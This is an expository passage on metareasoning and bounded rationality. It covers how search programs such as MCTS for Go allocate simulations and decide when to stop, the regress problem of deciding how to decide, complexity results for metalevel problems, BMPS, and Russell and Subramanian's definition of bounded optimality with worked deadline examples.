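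Suppose the leading move has averaged 0.6 over 400 simulations and another has averaged 0.5 over 200. UCB1 scores them at 0.779 and 0.753, so it simulates the leading move again. If the averages stayed the same, UCB1 would give that move about 9,100 of the first 10,000 simulations. This is sensible for a gambler, but the program has to identify the better move, which requires good estimates of both. Splitting 3,200 simulations equally between the moves would give about as accurate a comparison.

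When there are many moves, equal division wastes simulations on clearly bad ones. Tolpin and Shimony report that UCB usually has lower simple regret than equal division in practice, although the known theoretical guarantees are better for equal division in long runs. They tried two compromises. One gives half of the simulations to the option that currently looks best and divides the rest equally among the others. The other replaces ln *n* in the UCB formula with √*n*, which gives rarely tried options more weight. On 10,000 random problems with 32 options, these rules had lower simple regret than UCB over the whole range of budgets.

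The program chooses a move to make only at the top of the tree. Deeper down, it needs a good estimate of what each position is worth, and UCT is reasonable for that. Tolpin and Shimony therefore used their rules only for the first move of each simulated game and UCT for the rest. On a standard test problem about sailing across a lake, this combination beat plain UCT for almost every setting of the exploration constant, which replaces the 2 in the formula.

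### The tests on selection problems and Go

In Hay and colleagues' test with 25 options, UCB1 did worse than the blinkered policy even with a good stopping rule, so its weakness lay partly in which options it simulated. In a second test, also with 25 options, each method had a fixed budget of between 200 and 2,000 simulations, and the researchers averaged the results over 10,000 trials. UCB1 did considerably worse at every budget than rules that estimate the value of each simulation.

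Those rules need only the results so far, whereas the blinkered policy also needs probabilities for the possible success rates, which a Go program doesn't have. Let α be the leading move and β the second-best. For each remaining simulation, the value of testing another move *i* is at most

2(1 − *x̄*_α)/*nᵢ* × exp(−1.37(*x̄*_α − *x̄ᵢ*)² *nᵢ*),

and the value of testing the leader is at most

2*x̄*_β/*n*_α × exp(−1.37(*x̄*_α − *x̄*_β)² *n*_α).

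The exponential part gives an upper bound on the chance that more simulations will change the ranking, and the part before it gives an upper bound on how much such a change could gain. In the example above, the bounds are about 0.00026 for the rival and 0.00001 for the leader, so this rule simulates the rival, while UCB1 simulates the leader.

The Go program that won 64% of its games against UCT used this rule with a stopping threshold of one millionth. It stops after about 550 simulations of each move if the averages stay at 0.6 and 0.5, and after about 160 if they stay at 0.6 and 0.4.

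A result of 64% over 1,000 games is far too high to be due to chance, but the program differed from its opponent both in how it chose simulations and in when it stopped. *VOI-aware MCTS* (2012), a short paper also by Tolpin and Shimony, reports games in which both programs used the same average number of simulations. The new rule still won more often at most of the budgets they tried. Both studies used an engine that wasn't Pachi's strongest, because the extra features of the stronger ones would have obscured the comparison.

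The program's advantage was even larger when neither side could reuse simulations from earlier turns, though Hay and colleagues call that setting somewhat unfair to Pachi. The theory predicts this larger advantage because the formulas count only a simulation's effect on the current move, not the value of reusing it on later turns.

### Looking beyond the first move

The Go program calculated the value of simulations only from their effect on the choice of its next move. Sezener and Dayan (2020), in *Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS*, explain what this misses with an example. One room contains two boxes of money and another contains five. You choose a room and then take one box. The rooms are equally good if you have to choose the box blindly, but the room with five is better if you can look inside all the boxes once you are in the room.

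If each box is equally likely to contain any amount from 0 to 1, a blind choice is worth ½ on average in either room. If you can look in every box before choosing, you can expect 2/3 in the smaller room and 5/6 in the larger one. Sezener and Dayan call the value of an action when the later choice is blind its *static value*, and the value when that choice is fully informed its *dynamic value*. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) interprets the difference between them as the value of being able to change one's mind. An agent that thinks somewhat further after its first action can expect a value between the two.

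The example also shows how a computation can be useful without affecting the first move. If you have decided on the larger room, looking into one of its boxes in advance may not change that decision, but it can help you pick a better box. The earlier rule gives such a computation no value, while Sezener and Dayan's method includes the benefit of the better later choice.

Sezener and Dayan tested their method on artificial trees with 128 endings and at most 128 simulations. With related endings, choosing simulations by static value had the lowest regret. With unrelated endings, it only matched the best competing method, a Bayesian version of UCT, so part of its earlier advantage came from using the relationships between endings. On a small peg solitaire board, static values worked best when there were few simulations, and dynamic values did as well as the best competing method when there were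 many. They warn that the calculations take a lot of computation and may be worthwhile only when each simulation does too.

### Simple regret in later game programs

Researchers later applied the argument about simple regret to programs that combine tree search with neural networks. According to *Twice Sequential Monte Carlo for Tree Search* (2025), Danihelka and colleagues observed in 2022 that a program usually knows its simulation budget in advance and should therefore aim for low simple regret at the first move. Their method, Gumbel MCTS, uses *sequential halving* at that move.

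Suppose the program uses sequential halving to divide 320 simulations among 16 candidate moves, in four rounds of 80. In the first round, each move gets five simulations, and the program drops the worse half. The remaining eight get ten each, the next four get 20 each, and the last two get 40 each. The two strongest candidates end up with 75 simulations each, whereas UCB1 would favour the leader. *MiniZero* (2023) reports that Gumbel versions of the game programs AlphaZero and MuZero train better with small budgets. Sequential halving needs a fixed budget before it starts, so in this form it is a contract algorithm, and it doesn't determine how large the budget should be.

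The rule has since spread beyond games. *Planning in Branch-and-Bound* (2025) uses it to solve optimization problems exactly, and *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026) keeps it for the first move but changes how the search weighs uncertain estimates. *ε-Good Action Identification in Fixed-Budget Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) studies how likely a program with a fixed budget is to recommend a move that is worse than the best one by more than a chosen amount.

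Tuisov (2026), in *Search as Computation Allocation*, derives UCT from the value of a computation by making two approximations. First, the program considers how a simulation affects the choice at each position it passes through, instead of the choice of the actual move. Second, it replaces the expected improvement with an optimistic estimate of each option. Tuisov also derives the weighted A* search described earlier, assuming that the planner already has a route, that expanding a state reveals the best route through it, and that the heuristic's errors follow a simple model. Under these assumptions, the state most worth expanding is the one with the lowest *g* + *w* × *h*.

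He also shows why a program shouldn't simply run the computation that gives it the most information. Suppose it has to guess two facts. One is the result of a coin toss, and a wrong guess loses 0.01. The other is true 90% of the time, and a wrong guess loses 1. Learning the result of the toss gives more information (1 bit against 0.47) but saves only 0.005 on average. Learning the other fact saves 0.1, which is 20 times as much.

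### Stopping when the search has settled

How much a program can save by stopping early depends on how often further search would change its move. Lan, Tsai and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Stop*, measured this for full-sized Go with 6,400 simulations per position. In more than 62% of positions, the program settled on its final move after one simulation. The average across all positions was 692 simulations, so a program that could predict that point perfectly would save about 89% of its simulations.

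Lan and colleagues trained a network to predict whether the search would still change to a clearly better move. With this network, their program for NoGo, a variant of Go that forbids captures, ran 2.5 times as fast and won about as often. When it used the same average number of simulations as the original program, it won 61% of its games. On a 9 × 9 Go board, the speed-up was 1.66-fold. The network evaluates each early choice against the move the full search would have made, so it can't correct mistakes that the full search also makes.

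A stopping rule that requires certainty may save little computation. *Adaptive Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Test-time Compute Scaling* (2026) uses tree search to explore a language model's possible solutions to mathematics problems. Its strict rule stops the search once no remaining branch can lead to an acceptable answer, which happened in only about 5% of cases on the Math500 test set. A looser rule ignores branches whose first step scored badly, because these rarely recovered.

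A program can also use the simulations it saves elsewhere. In games with hidden information, it may build several search trees, each based on a different guess about what it can't see. In one method from *Dynamic Resource Allocation for Ensemble Determinization MCTS* (2026), the program gives its next simulation to the tree whose two most-visited moves have the closest visit counts, so a tree in which one move is clearly ahead gets no more.

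All of these programs work on a problem that stays the same while they search. *Finding the Time to Think* (Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues, 2026) studies games that change during the search. In its version of Pac-Man, the ghosts keep moving while the program plans, and in Speed Go the program's clock runs down. A fixed cost *c* no longer describes the loss from delay, because the same pause may be harmless in one position and fatal in another. The program therefore uses a small trained network to choose how long to search before each decision. In Speed Go, it can choose 16, 32, 64 or 96 simulations. Across five games, it did better than programs that always searched for the same length of time and programs that followed simple hand-written rules.

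## The cost of reasoning about reasoning

Choosing computations carefully itself takes computation. Russell's Othello program examined far fewer positions than its opponent, but that count left out the time the program spent choosing which ones to examine. If choosing takes more time than it saves, an agent would do better to follow a fixed order.

In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage pointed out that someone who bets on a remote digit of π can fully follow expected utility theory only by computing that digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize. He asked whether the theory could make allowance for the cost of thinking, "or would that entail paradox?" The economist Lipman begins *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (1991) with this question.

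### An endless series of controllers

The suspected paradox is an infinite regress, which follows from four assumptions:

1. An agent with limited time should choose its computations well.
2. Choosing them well takes computation.
3. That computation uses time the agent could have spent on the problem itself.
4. The agent should choose every costly computation well, including those it uses for choosing.

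The agent needs a controller for its computations, another to control the first, and so on. Suppose a program needs 10 seconds to work out how best to use the next minute. It should first check that 10 seconds is the right amount, which might take 2 seconds, and that check needs checking too. If each level takes a fifth as long as the one below, the total is only 12.5 seconds. But a real machine needs at least one instruction per level, so it can never finish infinitely many levels.

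*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) argues that subtracting a penalty from a plan's utility for the computation needed to evaluate it leads to a regress, because calculating the corrected utility also takes computation and so calls for another correction. It concludes that metareasoning is useful for some purposes, such as allocating resources in advance, but is not an adequate model of bounded rationality.

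In daily life, people stop after a level or two. *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide* (2014) describes the philosophical task as explaining what makes it rational to stop there, and Thorstad (2022), in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, counts the regress among the paradoxes in the title. Most replies reject one of the assumptions, or the step from them to an endless series of controllers:

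| Reply | What it denies |
|---|---|
| The top-level choice takes a short, constant time | That this choice uses enough time to need controlling |
| The agent follows a fixed rule | That the agent must choose every costly computation |
| A designer or a training process makes the choice beforehand | That choosing takes up the agent's time during the decision |
| One choice covers the options of every level | That each level needs its own controller |

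The last reply is Lipman's. In his example, one action pays $100, and the other pays nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. The agent knows this rule but not whether the number is prime. It could also test the number on a computer, or buy a book of algorithms to find a better test. Lipman keeps adding such options, together with the agent's uncertainty about each, and proves that this eventually produces a set that needs no further additions, though it may take more than an ordinary infinite sequence of steps. The agent then takes the option in this set that seems best.

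The economist building the model works through the sequence, not the agent. Lipman's proof therefore shows that economists can consistently describe a limited agent as choosing the best option it perceives. The proof is of little help to a programmer, because what seems best to the agent may be a poor choice.

In *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, Mongin (2000) draws the opposite conclusion from the regress. Using a simple model of a firm, he argues that optimizing is sometimes irrational because its internal costs are out of proportion to what it achieves. He thinks the regress also undermines the more cautious view that a theorist can always describe a rational act as an optimal one. He admits that his conclusions depend on the model's assumptions.

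### How hard it is to choose computations well

The regress can matter in practice because even simple versions of the metalevel problem can be very hard, as Conitzer and Sandholm (2003) proved in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*.

In one version, a newspaper company receives its orders at midnight and needs delivery routes for three cities by 5 a.m. An anytime algorithm can improve the routes for any city, and the company knows exactly how much each amount of computing would save. With five hours, it can save at most 2.5, for instance by spending three hours on one city and two on another. With six hours, it can save 4 by spending all six on the third city. One extra hour changes the whole plan because the sixth hour spent on the third city adds at least 1.5 to the savings.

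Conitzer and Sandholm proved that this problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. Suppose each city's algorithm needs a setup period before it saves anything. The company then has to find a set of cities whose setup periods fit into the night and whose savings are large enough. This is the knapsack problem, in which a hiker must choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. If returns diminish from the start, the problem is easy, as it was for the robot at the conveyor belt. But Conitzer and Sandholm point out that real algorithms often have a setup phase, and that some start improving again after they switch to a new method. The difficulty is still fairly mild, because if the company divides the night into 300 one-minute slots, a computer can find the best plan by adding one city at a time.

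Uncertainty about what a computation will reveal causes a different difficulty. A robot can dig for gold, silver or copper at three different sites, or not dig at all, which is worth 1. It has five units of time for tests:

| Metal | Chance of finding it | Value if found | Time for a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 1/8 | 5 | 2 |
| Silver | 1/2 | 3 | 3 |
| Copper | 1/2 | 2 | 2 |

The tests for silver and copper are always right, and the test for gold is right 14 times out of 15. The best plan is to test for silver first, then for gold if there is silver and for copper if there isn't. Its expected value is 2.28, compared with 2.25 for the best plan that starts with copper and 2.23 for the best that starts with gold. With three sites, the robot can compare every plan. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that finding the best first test is NP-hard in general, even if each option has at most one test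 and its value can only be −1, 0 or 1.

The hardest problem they studied is choosing which tests to run to resolve a single uncertain fact. A robot at the edge of a floor doesn't know whether the gap in front of it is a staircase, a hole or a canyon. If the robot has time for only one test, it should check whether it is inside a building, because being inside would prove that the gap is a staircase. If it has time for two, it should start by dropping an object and listening. This test can't identify the gap on its own, but it shows which test to run next, and it raises the expected utility from 1/3 to 5/12.

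In general, this problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Such problems include planning a long game against chance. The proof treats each question as the robot's move and each answer as a random move in reply.

These are worst-case results, so typical problems may be easier. Conitzer and Sandholm say they intend them only as evidence that the policies decision theory recommends aren't always feasible, not as an argument against metareasoning. Their suggestions for future work include approximate methods and algorithms that control the metareasoning itself, which would add another level of metareasoning.

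### An agent that plans and acts by turns

In *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015), Lin, Kolobov and colleagues study agents that have to decide at every step whether to think or act. Their examples include a Mars rover with a sandstorm approaching. The rover can carry out the action its planner currently recommends or let the planner run a little longer. The best choice depends on both the rover's situation and how far the planner has got.

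They prove that finding the best policy for these choices takes at most polynomially longer than running the planner to the end. But the proof sets up the metalevel problem by running the planner until it finishes, and by then the rover already has its plan and no longer needs to decide how long to plan. The result also assumes that the rover knows in advance how each step will change the planner's internal state. Since metareasoning adds substantial work, the rover would also have to decide how to divide its time between that work and planning, which starts the regress again.

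Lin and colleagues therefore use an approximation. Their planner keeps an upper bound on the expected cost of each action and lowers these bounds as it runs. They assume that the next round of planning will lower each bound by at most as much as the last round did, and that the agent will do no further planning after that round.

Suppose action A has a bound of 20, which fell by 1 in the last round, and action B has a bound of 22, which fell by 5. If both bounds fall by the same fraction *r* of their last change, they become 20 − *r* and 22 − 5*r*, and B becomes the better action when *r* is above ½. If every value of *r* from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the expected gain is 0.5, so another round is worthwhile if the penalty for the extra computation is less than that. Treating the two changes as independent would give 0.63. The independent version did worse in tests by Lin and colleagues,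 probably because it overestimates the value of thinking.

To measure how much an agent could benefit, they define the *metareasoning gap* as the expected cost of the agent's initial policy divided by the expected cost of the best metareasoning policy. They can't compute the second figure, so they replace it with the cost of the best plan when thinking is free, which gives an upper limit on the gap. The tests took place on a grid of 100 × 100 squares with strong winds:

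| Test | Cost of initial policy | Cost of best plan | Upper limit on gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varying cost of thinking | 1,089 | 103.9 | 10.5 |
| Varying cost of acting | 767.3 | 68.1 | 11.3 |
| Starting square where thinking and acting are expensive | 979 | 113.5 | 8.6 |
| Wind moves the agent while it thinks | 251.4 | 66 | 3.8 |
| The same, with a helpful wind added | 119.4 | 66 | 1.8 |

In the first two tests, the metareasoner did better than every simple rule, even when each rule used its best setting. It also did well in the third, where it learned to leave the high-penalty square before thinking further. In the fourth, the wind pushed the agent away from its goal during each pause. Planning for one to three rounds at the start and then acting was close to optimal there, while the metareasoner sometimes paused too long and got stuck.

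Lin and colleagues conclude that their method works best when the gap is large, but the last test doesn't fit this pattern. It had the smallest starting gap, yet the method did much better than in the fourth test because the helpful wind let the agent recover from its mistakes. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the gap at the starting square is not an ideal measure. They also tried predicting several rounds of thinking ahead, but prediction errors accumulated and made the results worse.

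### Dividing time between planning and execution

Another way to limit metareasoning is to give it a fixed share of the time. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, divide the total time into three parts: carrying out a solution, planning how to carry it out, and deciding how to divide the time between the two. They stop the regress by keeping the last part short and constant.

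In one of their models, planning makes the execution faster. After *x* minutes of execution, the quality of the result is 1 − e^(−*rx*). The rate *r* starts at *r*₀ and rises by *g* for each minute of planning, so after *p* minutes it is *r*₀ + *gp*. The agent wants to reach a target quality *q* as soon as possible. If *L* stands for −ln(1 − *q*), the total time is

*p* + *L*/(*r*₀ + *gp*),

which is shortest when

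*p* = (√(*gL*) − *r*₀)/*g*.

If this figure is negative, the agent should start at once without planning. Suppose *r*₀ and *g* are both 0.1. The best times, in minutes, are then:

| Target quality | Planning | Execution | Total | Total without planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 4.3 | 6.9 |
| 0.90 | 3.8 | 4.8 | 8.6 | 23.0 |
| 0.99 | 5.8 | 6.8 | 12.6 | 46.1 |

The agent should plan longer when the target is higher and less when it already executes quickly. If *r*₀ is 0.5, for instance, it can reach a quality of 0.9 in 4.6 minutes without planning, and any planning would delay it.

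The agent can evaluate this formula almost instantly, but it needs *g*, which could take time to estimate. A rough estimate is often good enough. Suppose the agent assumes that *g* is 0.1 and plans for 3.8 minutes, but the true value is 0.02. It reaches a quality of 0.9 after 16.9 minutes, compared with 16.5 for the best division of time. The estimate was wrong by a factor of five, but the agent took only about 3% longer. In such cases, another level of reasoning could save very little time, so the agent can reasonably stop. If planning didn't help at all, the agent would lose more time, taking 26.8 minutes instead of 23.0.

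### Fixed rules and stored answers

The simplest controller is a fixed rule, such as Russell and Wefald's assumption that the next computation will be the last. It takes little computation, but a designer has to set the rule correctly. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, planning for a set number of rounds and then acting could do well, but the best number of rounds varied between tests.

A designer can also solve the metalevel problem in advance and store the answers. Zilberstein's compiled programs look up how to divide their time, and Hansen and Zilberstein's monitoring table specifies when to check progress. Looking up an answer takes almost no time, but the table can be very large if the agent may face many different situations.

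### Learning which computations to run

A program can also learn a formula that estimates the value of each computation, so it doesn't have to store an answer for every situation. *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) describes one such method, *Bayesian metalevel policy search* (BMPS), which learns a policy for the metalevel decision process.

BMPS uses the fact that the benefit of a computation, before subtracting any costs, lies between two limits. It is at least the myopic value, the gain from running this computation and then acting, and at most the value of perfect information. The upper limit can be far too high when there are many unknown facts, so BMPS also calculates the value of learning only the facts relevant to that computation. It combines the three in a score:

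*w*₁ × (myopic value) + *w*₂ × (value of perfect information) + *w*₃ × (value of the relevant facts) − *w*₄ × (cost).

The first three weights add up to 1. The last is at least 1 because running one computation may lead the agent to run others. The agent runs the computation with the highest score and acts when no score is positive.

The earlier problem, in which option B is the better choice only if it passes two tests, shows why this helps. The first test has a myopic value of zero and costs 0.5, so a myopic agent stops, but perfect information is worth 1. If *w*₄ is 1 and the weights on the last two values add up to more than ½, the first test has a positive score and the agent follows the optimal policy. It runs the first test, then stops if B fails, because all three values fall to zero, or runs the other test if B passes, because all three rise to 2.

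To find good weights, BMPS tries different settings on many simulated problems. It uses Bayesian optimization, which chooses each new setting based on the results so far. The search covers only three of the four weights, because the first three must add up to 1, so any two of them determine the third.

Callaway and colleagues first tested BMPS on a simple prediction, such as whether a stock will rise or fall. The agent could collect up to 29 pieces of evidence, with a penalty for each. BMPS scored at most 5.2% lower than the optimal policy. In cases where the optimal policy collected more than one piece, BMPS scored about 20% higher on average than the myopic policy. When the penalty was high, the myopic value alone perfectly predicted the true value of a computation. When the penalty was low, the value of perfect information mattered more, because the agent would often keep computing.

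The next tasks were to choose among two to five options with unknown success rates, as in Hay and colleagues' experiments, and to plan a route through a branching tree of hidden rewards. The table gives the average reward minus the cost of computing, per step of the route in the second task:

| Policy | Choosing an option | Planning a route |
|---|---|---|
| BMPS | 0.654 | 0.392 |
| Blinkered | 0.656 | 0.368 |
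| Myopic | 0.60 | 0.307 |
| Always compute as much as possible | 0.20 | −1.740 |

The optimal policy scored 0.660 when choosing an option. For planning, Callaway and colleagues could compute it only for the two smallest tree sizes, where it scored 0.373 and BMPS scored 0.367. A general-purpose neural network scored only 0.58 when choosing an option, although it trained on more than five times as many problems as BMPS. The blinkered policy did slightly better than BMPS on that task, but the researchers had to adapt it for planning because one hidden reward can affect several routes.

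These scores leave out the time BMPS takes to choose a computation. Callaway and colleagues counted that time in a simulated emergency in which a manager has 24 hours to decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado. The penalty is 1 for evacuating a city and 20 for failing to evacuate one that suffers heavy damage, so evacuation is worthwhile if the chance of such damage is above 5%. The initial estimate for each city is 10%. One reassuring weather simulation lowers it to exactly 5%, which gives no reason to change the decision, but a second lowers it to 3.3%. A myopic agent would therefore see no value in running a first simulation.

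BMPS took 1 to 3 milliseconds to choose a simulation, while each simulation took between 15 minutes and 16 hours. The researchers allowed 3.6 seconds per choice to be safe, and even then the total time spent choosing was enough for at most one more simulation. However long each simulation took, BMPS led to better decisions than dividing the simulations equally among the cities. In further tests with unrealistically fast simulations, BMPS often did better than equal division even when it could run only half as many simulations. It stopped being useful when choosing a simulation took much longer than running one.

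Dividing the simulations equally is an easy policy to beat, and the comparison leaves out the time spent training. If training takes ten hours and saves one minute per decision, the agent needs 600 decisions to recover that time, so training is not worthwhile for an agent that faces the problem only once. Someone also has to decide how long to train, so the regress remains, but a designer can deal with it before the agent has to act. BMPS also needs an exact model of how each computation will change the agent's beliefs, and the time needed to calculate the exact value of perfect information grows exponentially with the number of unknown facts.

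### How people decide what to think about

Callaway and colleagues based their method on research into human thinking. They cite evidence that people learn from experience which mental operations are worthwhile, in some cases by simple trial and error, without a model of their own thinking. This would let people choose quickly what to think about, without solving the metalevel problem each time. *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) uses BMPS to find planning strategies that people could use.

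Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov 3.5–2.5, evaluated 200 million positions per second, while Kasparov evaluated about three. The difference suggests that Kasparov was very selective, but he may also have understood far more about each position, so the comparison can't show how much he gained by choosing his computations well.

In psychology, *resource-rational analysis* explains behaviour as the best use of limited time and mental capacity. One objection is that researchers can make almost any behaviour look optimal if they are free to choose how much time and effort they assume thinking takes. They could explain why someone predicts a stock price after seeing one piece of evidence by assuming that thinking takes that person a lot of effort, and why someone else collects twenty pieces by assuming that it takes little.

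Researchers can test an explanation based on mental effort by estimating the effort in one situation and using that estimate to predict behaviour in another. Suppose a piece of information is worth 1 to a person, but they buy it only when the price is below 0.8. The researcher can infer that the effort of using it offsets 0.2 of its value. If similar information is worth 3 in another decision, the person should buy it at any price below 2.8. If they stop buying at 1.5, the explanation has failed, unless the researcher can show independently that the second decision takes more effort.

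## Bounded optimality as the best program for a given machine

Resource-rational analysis evaluates a whole way of thinking rather than single decisions. Bounded optimality evaluates machines in the same way, and Russell and Subramanian defined it formally in 1995. They thought earlier methods of controlling computation, including Russell's own, offered useful insights, but saw no reason to suppose any of them was optimal. If a designer compares whole programs instead, the comparison automatically includes the time each program spends controlling its own computation, because that time delays the agent's actions.

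### From agent functions to programs

The definition begins with what an agent does, leaving aside how it does it. An *agent function* gives an action for every possible history of percepts (the agent's observations). The action can be null, for instance while the agent is still thinking.

An *environment* has a starting state, a rule for how each action changes the state, and a rule for what the agent perceives. An agent function *f* in an environment *E* produces a particular course of events, and a utility function assigns it a score. Russell and Subramanian call this score V(*f*, *E*). If the designer expects that the agent could face any of several environments, the agent's value is its average score, weighted by the probability of each environment. The utility function describes what the designer wants, and the agent doesn't need to contain a copy of it.

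A perfectly rational agent has the agent function with the highest value of all, whether or not any machine could produce it.

At each time step, a machine *M* running a program *l* takes in a percept, carries out a limited number of instructions, updates its internal state and produces an action. If the program hasn't reached a decision, the action may be null or a repeat of the last one. The program and machine together determine an agent function, which Russell and Subramanian write as Agent(*l*, *M*). Feasible(*M*) is their notation for the set of all agent functions that *M* can produce by running some program.

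This set is usually a small fraction of all agent functions. Suppose that at each of three steps, an agent sees a light that is either on or off and answers yes or no. It can encounter 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 histories, so there are 2^14 = 16,384 agent functions. A machine whose programs are eight bits long has only 256 programs, so it can implement fewer than 2% of those functions.

A machine's speed also limits which agent functions it can implement. A machine that takes three seconds to multiply two long numbers can compute their product, but it can't implement the agent function that gives the product after one second. It can only implement one that does nothing for three seconds and then answers. Feasibility is therefore stricter than computability, because it requires a program to return the right output at the right moment rather than just eventually.

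The *bounded-optimal* program is then

*l*_opt = argmax V(*l*, *M*, **E**), over all programs *l* that *M* can run,

where **E** is the set of environments with their probabilities, and argmax picks out the program with the highest value. Several programs may tie for first place.

### Why some program always meets the standard

A finite machine has a finite number of programs, so at least one of them must have the highest value. Perfect and metalevel rationality may be unattainable, because both can require choices that no program could make in time.

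Suppose one chess program explores moves in a fixed order and averages 0.7 points a game. Another first works out the best order for each position, which makes its search more efficient but takes so long that it averages only 0.6. If these were the machine's only programs, the first would be bounded-optimal. It would explore the wrong moves in many positions, and someone who judged each decision separately could always find a better use of the time. But no available program avoids those mistakes without making worse ones elsewhere. Comparing the programs by their average scores also doesn't require another controller to decide how long to spend choosing an order, so the regress doesn't arise inside the agent.

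The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* describes a related principle, "ought implies can", as suggesting that an agent's limitations constrain what it ought to do. Applied to single actions, the principle has little effect in chess. For almost any position, the machine could run some program that has the best move stored and plays it immediately. The machine can't run one program that does this for every position, so we only see its limit when we consider how the same program behaves across many situations.

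For this reason, Russell (2017), in *Defining Intelligence*, says that the notion of a rational action makes no sense for a bounded system, and that we can only ask which configuration would do best on average on the decision problems the system meets in the real world. This claim is stronger than the 1995 definition requires. One could still call an action rational in a derived sense if the bounded-optimal program would take it, though it might be a poor action that an observer could improve on.

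Russell and Subramanian compare their shift from actions to programs with a shift in ethics from judging individual acts to judging rules of conduct. They also cite Daniel Dennett's example of a philosophy department deciding whom to admit to its PhD program. The department can't study every applicant exhaustively, so it needs a procedure, and Dennett concludes that the best one may be neither elegant nor illuminating.

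Game theory has a result closer to their own. In the Prisoners' Dilemma, two players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each gains by defecting whatever the other does. If they play a known number of rounds, perfectly rational players defect every time. Nobody can retaliate after the last round, so both defect in it. Cooperation in the round before then can't affect what follows, so they defect there too, and so on back to the first. Abraham Neyman proved in 1985 that an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists if each player is instead a simple machine whose number of internal states is less than exponential in the number of rounds. In the simplest case, a machine with fewer states than there are rounds can't count to the last one, so it can't wait until then to defect. Russell and Subramanian regard this as a bounded optimality result in which the limit is on memory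 instead of speed.

### Three procedures under different deadlines

To prove that an agent is bounded-optimal, a designer has to specify the environment, the utility function and the machine, then give a construction method and show that it works. Russell and Subramanian did this for a simple class of agents that operate in *episodic* environments, where each decision has no effect on the next.

The agent has a set of decision procedures, each with a running time and a quality, which is the expected utility of acting on its recommendation at once. A program is a fixed sequence of these procedures. The machine runs them in order, and when the deadline arrives or the sequence ends, it acts on the best recommendation it has. Suppose there are three procedures:

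| Procedure | Quality | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.3 | 2 s |
| Second | 0.5 | 5 s |
| Third | 0.7 | 7 s |

With a known deadline of 10 seconds, the best program is the third procedure alone, worth 0.7. With a deadline of 6 seconds, the third can't finish, so the best program is the second, worth 0.5. Russell and Subramanian prove in their first theorem that whenever the deadline is known, it is optimal to run only the highest-quality procedure that finishes in time, since running another one first can't improve the final answer.

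If delay instead reduces value by a constant 0.1 per second, the first procedure is best, with a net value of 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, while the other two have a net value of zero. The second theorem is that, when delay reduces value at a constant rate *c*, it is optimal to run the single procedure with the highest quality − *c* × time. In this example, the third procedure is best if *c* is below 0.08, and the first is best if *c* is between 0.08 and 0.15. Above 0.15, none is worth running. The second procedure is never the best at any constant rate, although it was the best for the six-second deadline.

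A sequence becomes useful when the deadline is uncertain. Suppose the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment between 0 and 10 seconds, and a herald signals its arrival. The first procedure finishes in time 80% of the time. If the second runs after it, both are finished after 7 seconds, which is before the deadline 30% of the time. The agent therefore has only the first answer in 50% of cases and also has the second in 30%, so the value of the sequence is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.30.

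| Program | Finishing times | Value |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2 s | 0.24 |
| Second | 5 s | 0.25 |
| Third | 7 s | 0.21 |
| First, then second | 2 s, 7 s | 0.30 |
| First, then third | 2 s, 9 s | 0.28 |
| Second, then third | 5 s, 12 s | 0.25 |
| All three in order | 2 s, 7 s, 14 s | 0.30 |

Adding the third procedure at the end makes no difference because it can never finish before the last possible deadline. The first procedure would be the worst choice under a known deadline of 10 seconds, but it is worth including here because it gives the agent something to act on if the deadline comes early. Its quality must be high enough to justify delaying the second procedure. In Russell and Subramanian's version of the example, its quality is only 0.2, and several programs, including the second procedure alone, tie at 0.25.

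### Finding the best sequence

Three procedures can form 15 sequences if none is repeated, and the number grows quickly as procedures are added. Russell and Subramanian show that the designer can ignore most of them. An agent gains nothing by running a worse procedure after a better one, because it would still act on the better answer. Dropping the worse procedure also lets any later ones start sooner. Some optimal sequence must therefore run its procedures in increasing order of quality, which leaves only the seven in the table. By a similar argument, the running times in some optimal sequence never decrease, since a slower procedure is not worth running just before a faster one that is at least as good.

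For the remaining sequences, they use dynamic programming. Number the procedures from worst to best, and let S(*i*, *t*) be the highest value of any sequence that ends with procedure *i* at time *t*. Then

S(*i*, *t*) = max over *k* < *i* of [S(*k*, *t* − *tᵢ*) + (*qᵢ* − *q_k*)(1 − P(*t*))].

Here *tᵢ* and *qᵢ* are the running time and quality of procedure *i*, *k* is the procedure before it, and P(*t*) is the probability that the deadline has arrived by time *t*. If procedure *i* is the first in the sequence, *k* is 0 and the terms for *k* are zero. Finishing procedure *i* raises the quality of the available answer from *q_k* to *qᵢ*, but only if the deadline hasn't arrived.

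In the example, the first procedure contributes 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. Adding the second raises the quality by 0.2 with a probability of 0.3, which adds 0.06 for a total of 0.30. Adding the third instead raises the quality by 0.4, but only with a probability of 0.1, for a total of 0.28. The computer stores the best value for each procedure and finishing time, so it never evaluates the same beginning of a sequence twice.

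The amount of work depends on the form of the deadline. In the table below, *n* is the number of procedures and *L* is their total running time in time steps.

| Deadline | Form of an optimal program | Work grows in proportion to |
|---|---|---|
| Known time | One procedure | *n* |
| Constant cost of delay | One procedure | *n* |
| Uniform, over longer than *L* | A sequence | *n*² |
| Uniform, over less than *L* | A sequence | *n*³ |
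| Exponential | A sequence | *n*² |
| Any other distribution | A sequence | *n*² × *L* |

If the deadline follows an exponential distribution, the chance that it arrives in the next second is always the same, given that it hasn't arrived yet. This makes the calculation easier, because the chance that the deadline interrupts a procedure doesn't depend on when the procedure started.

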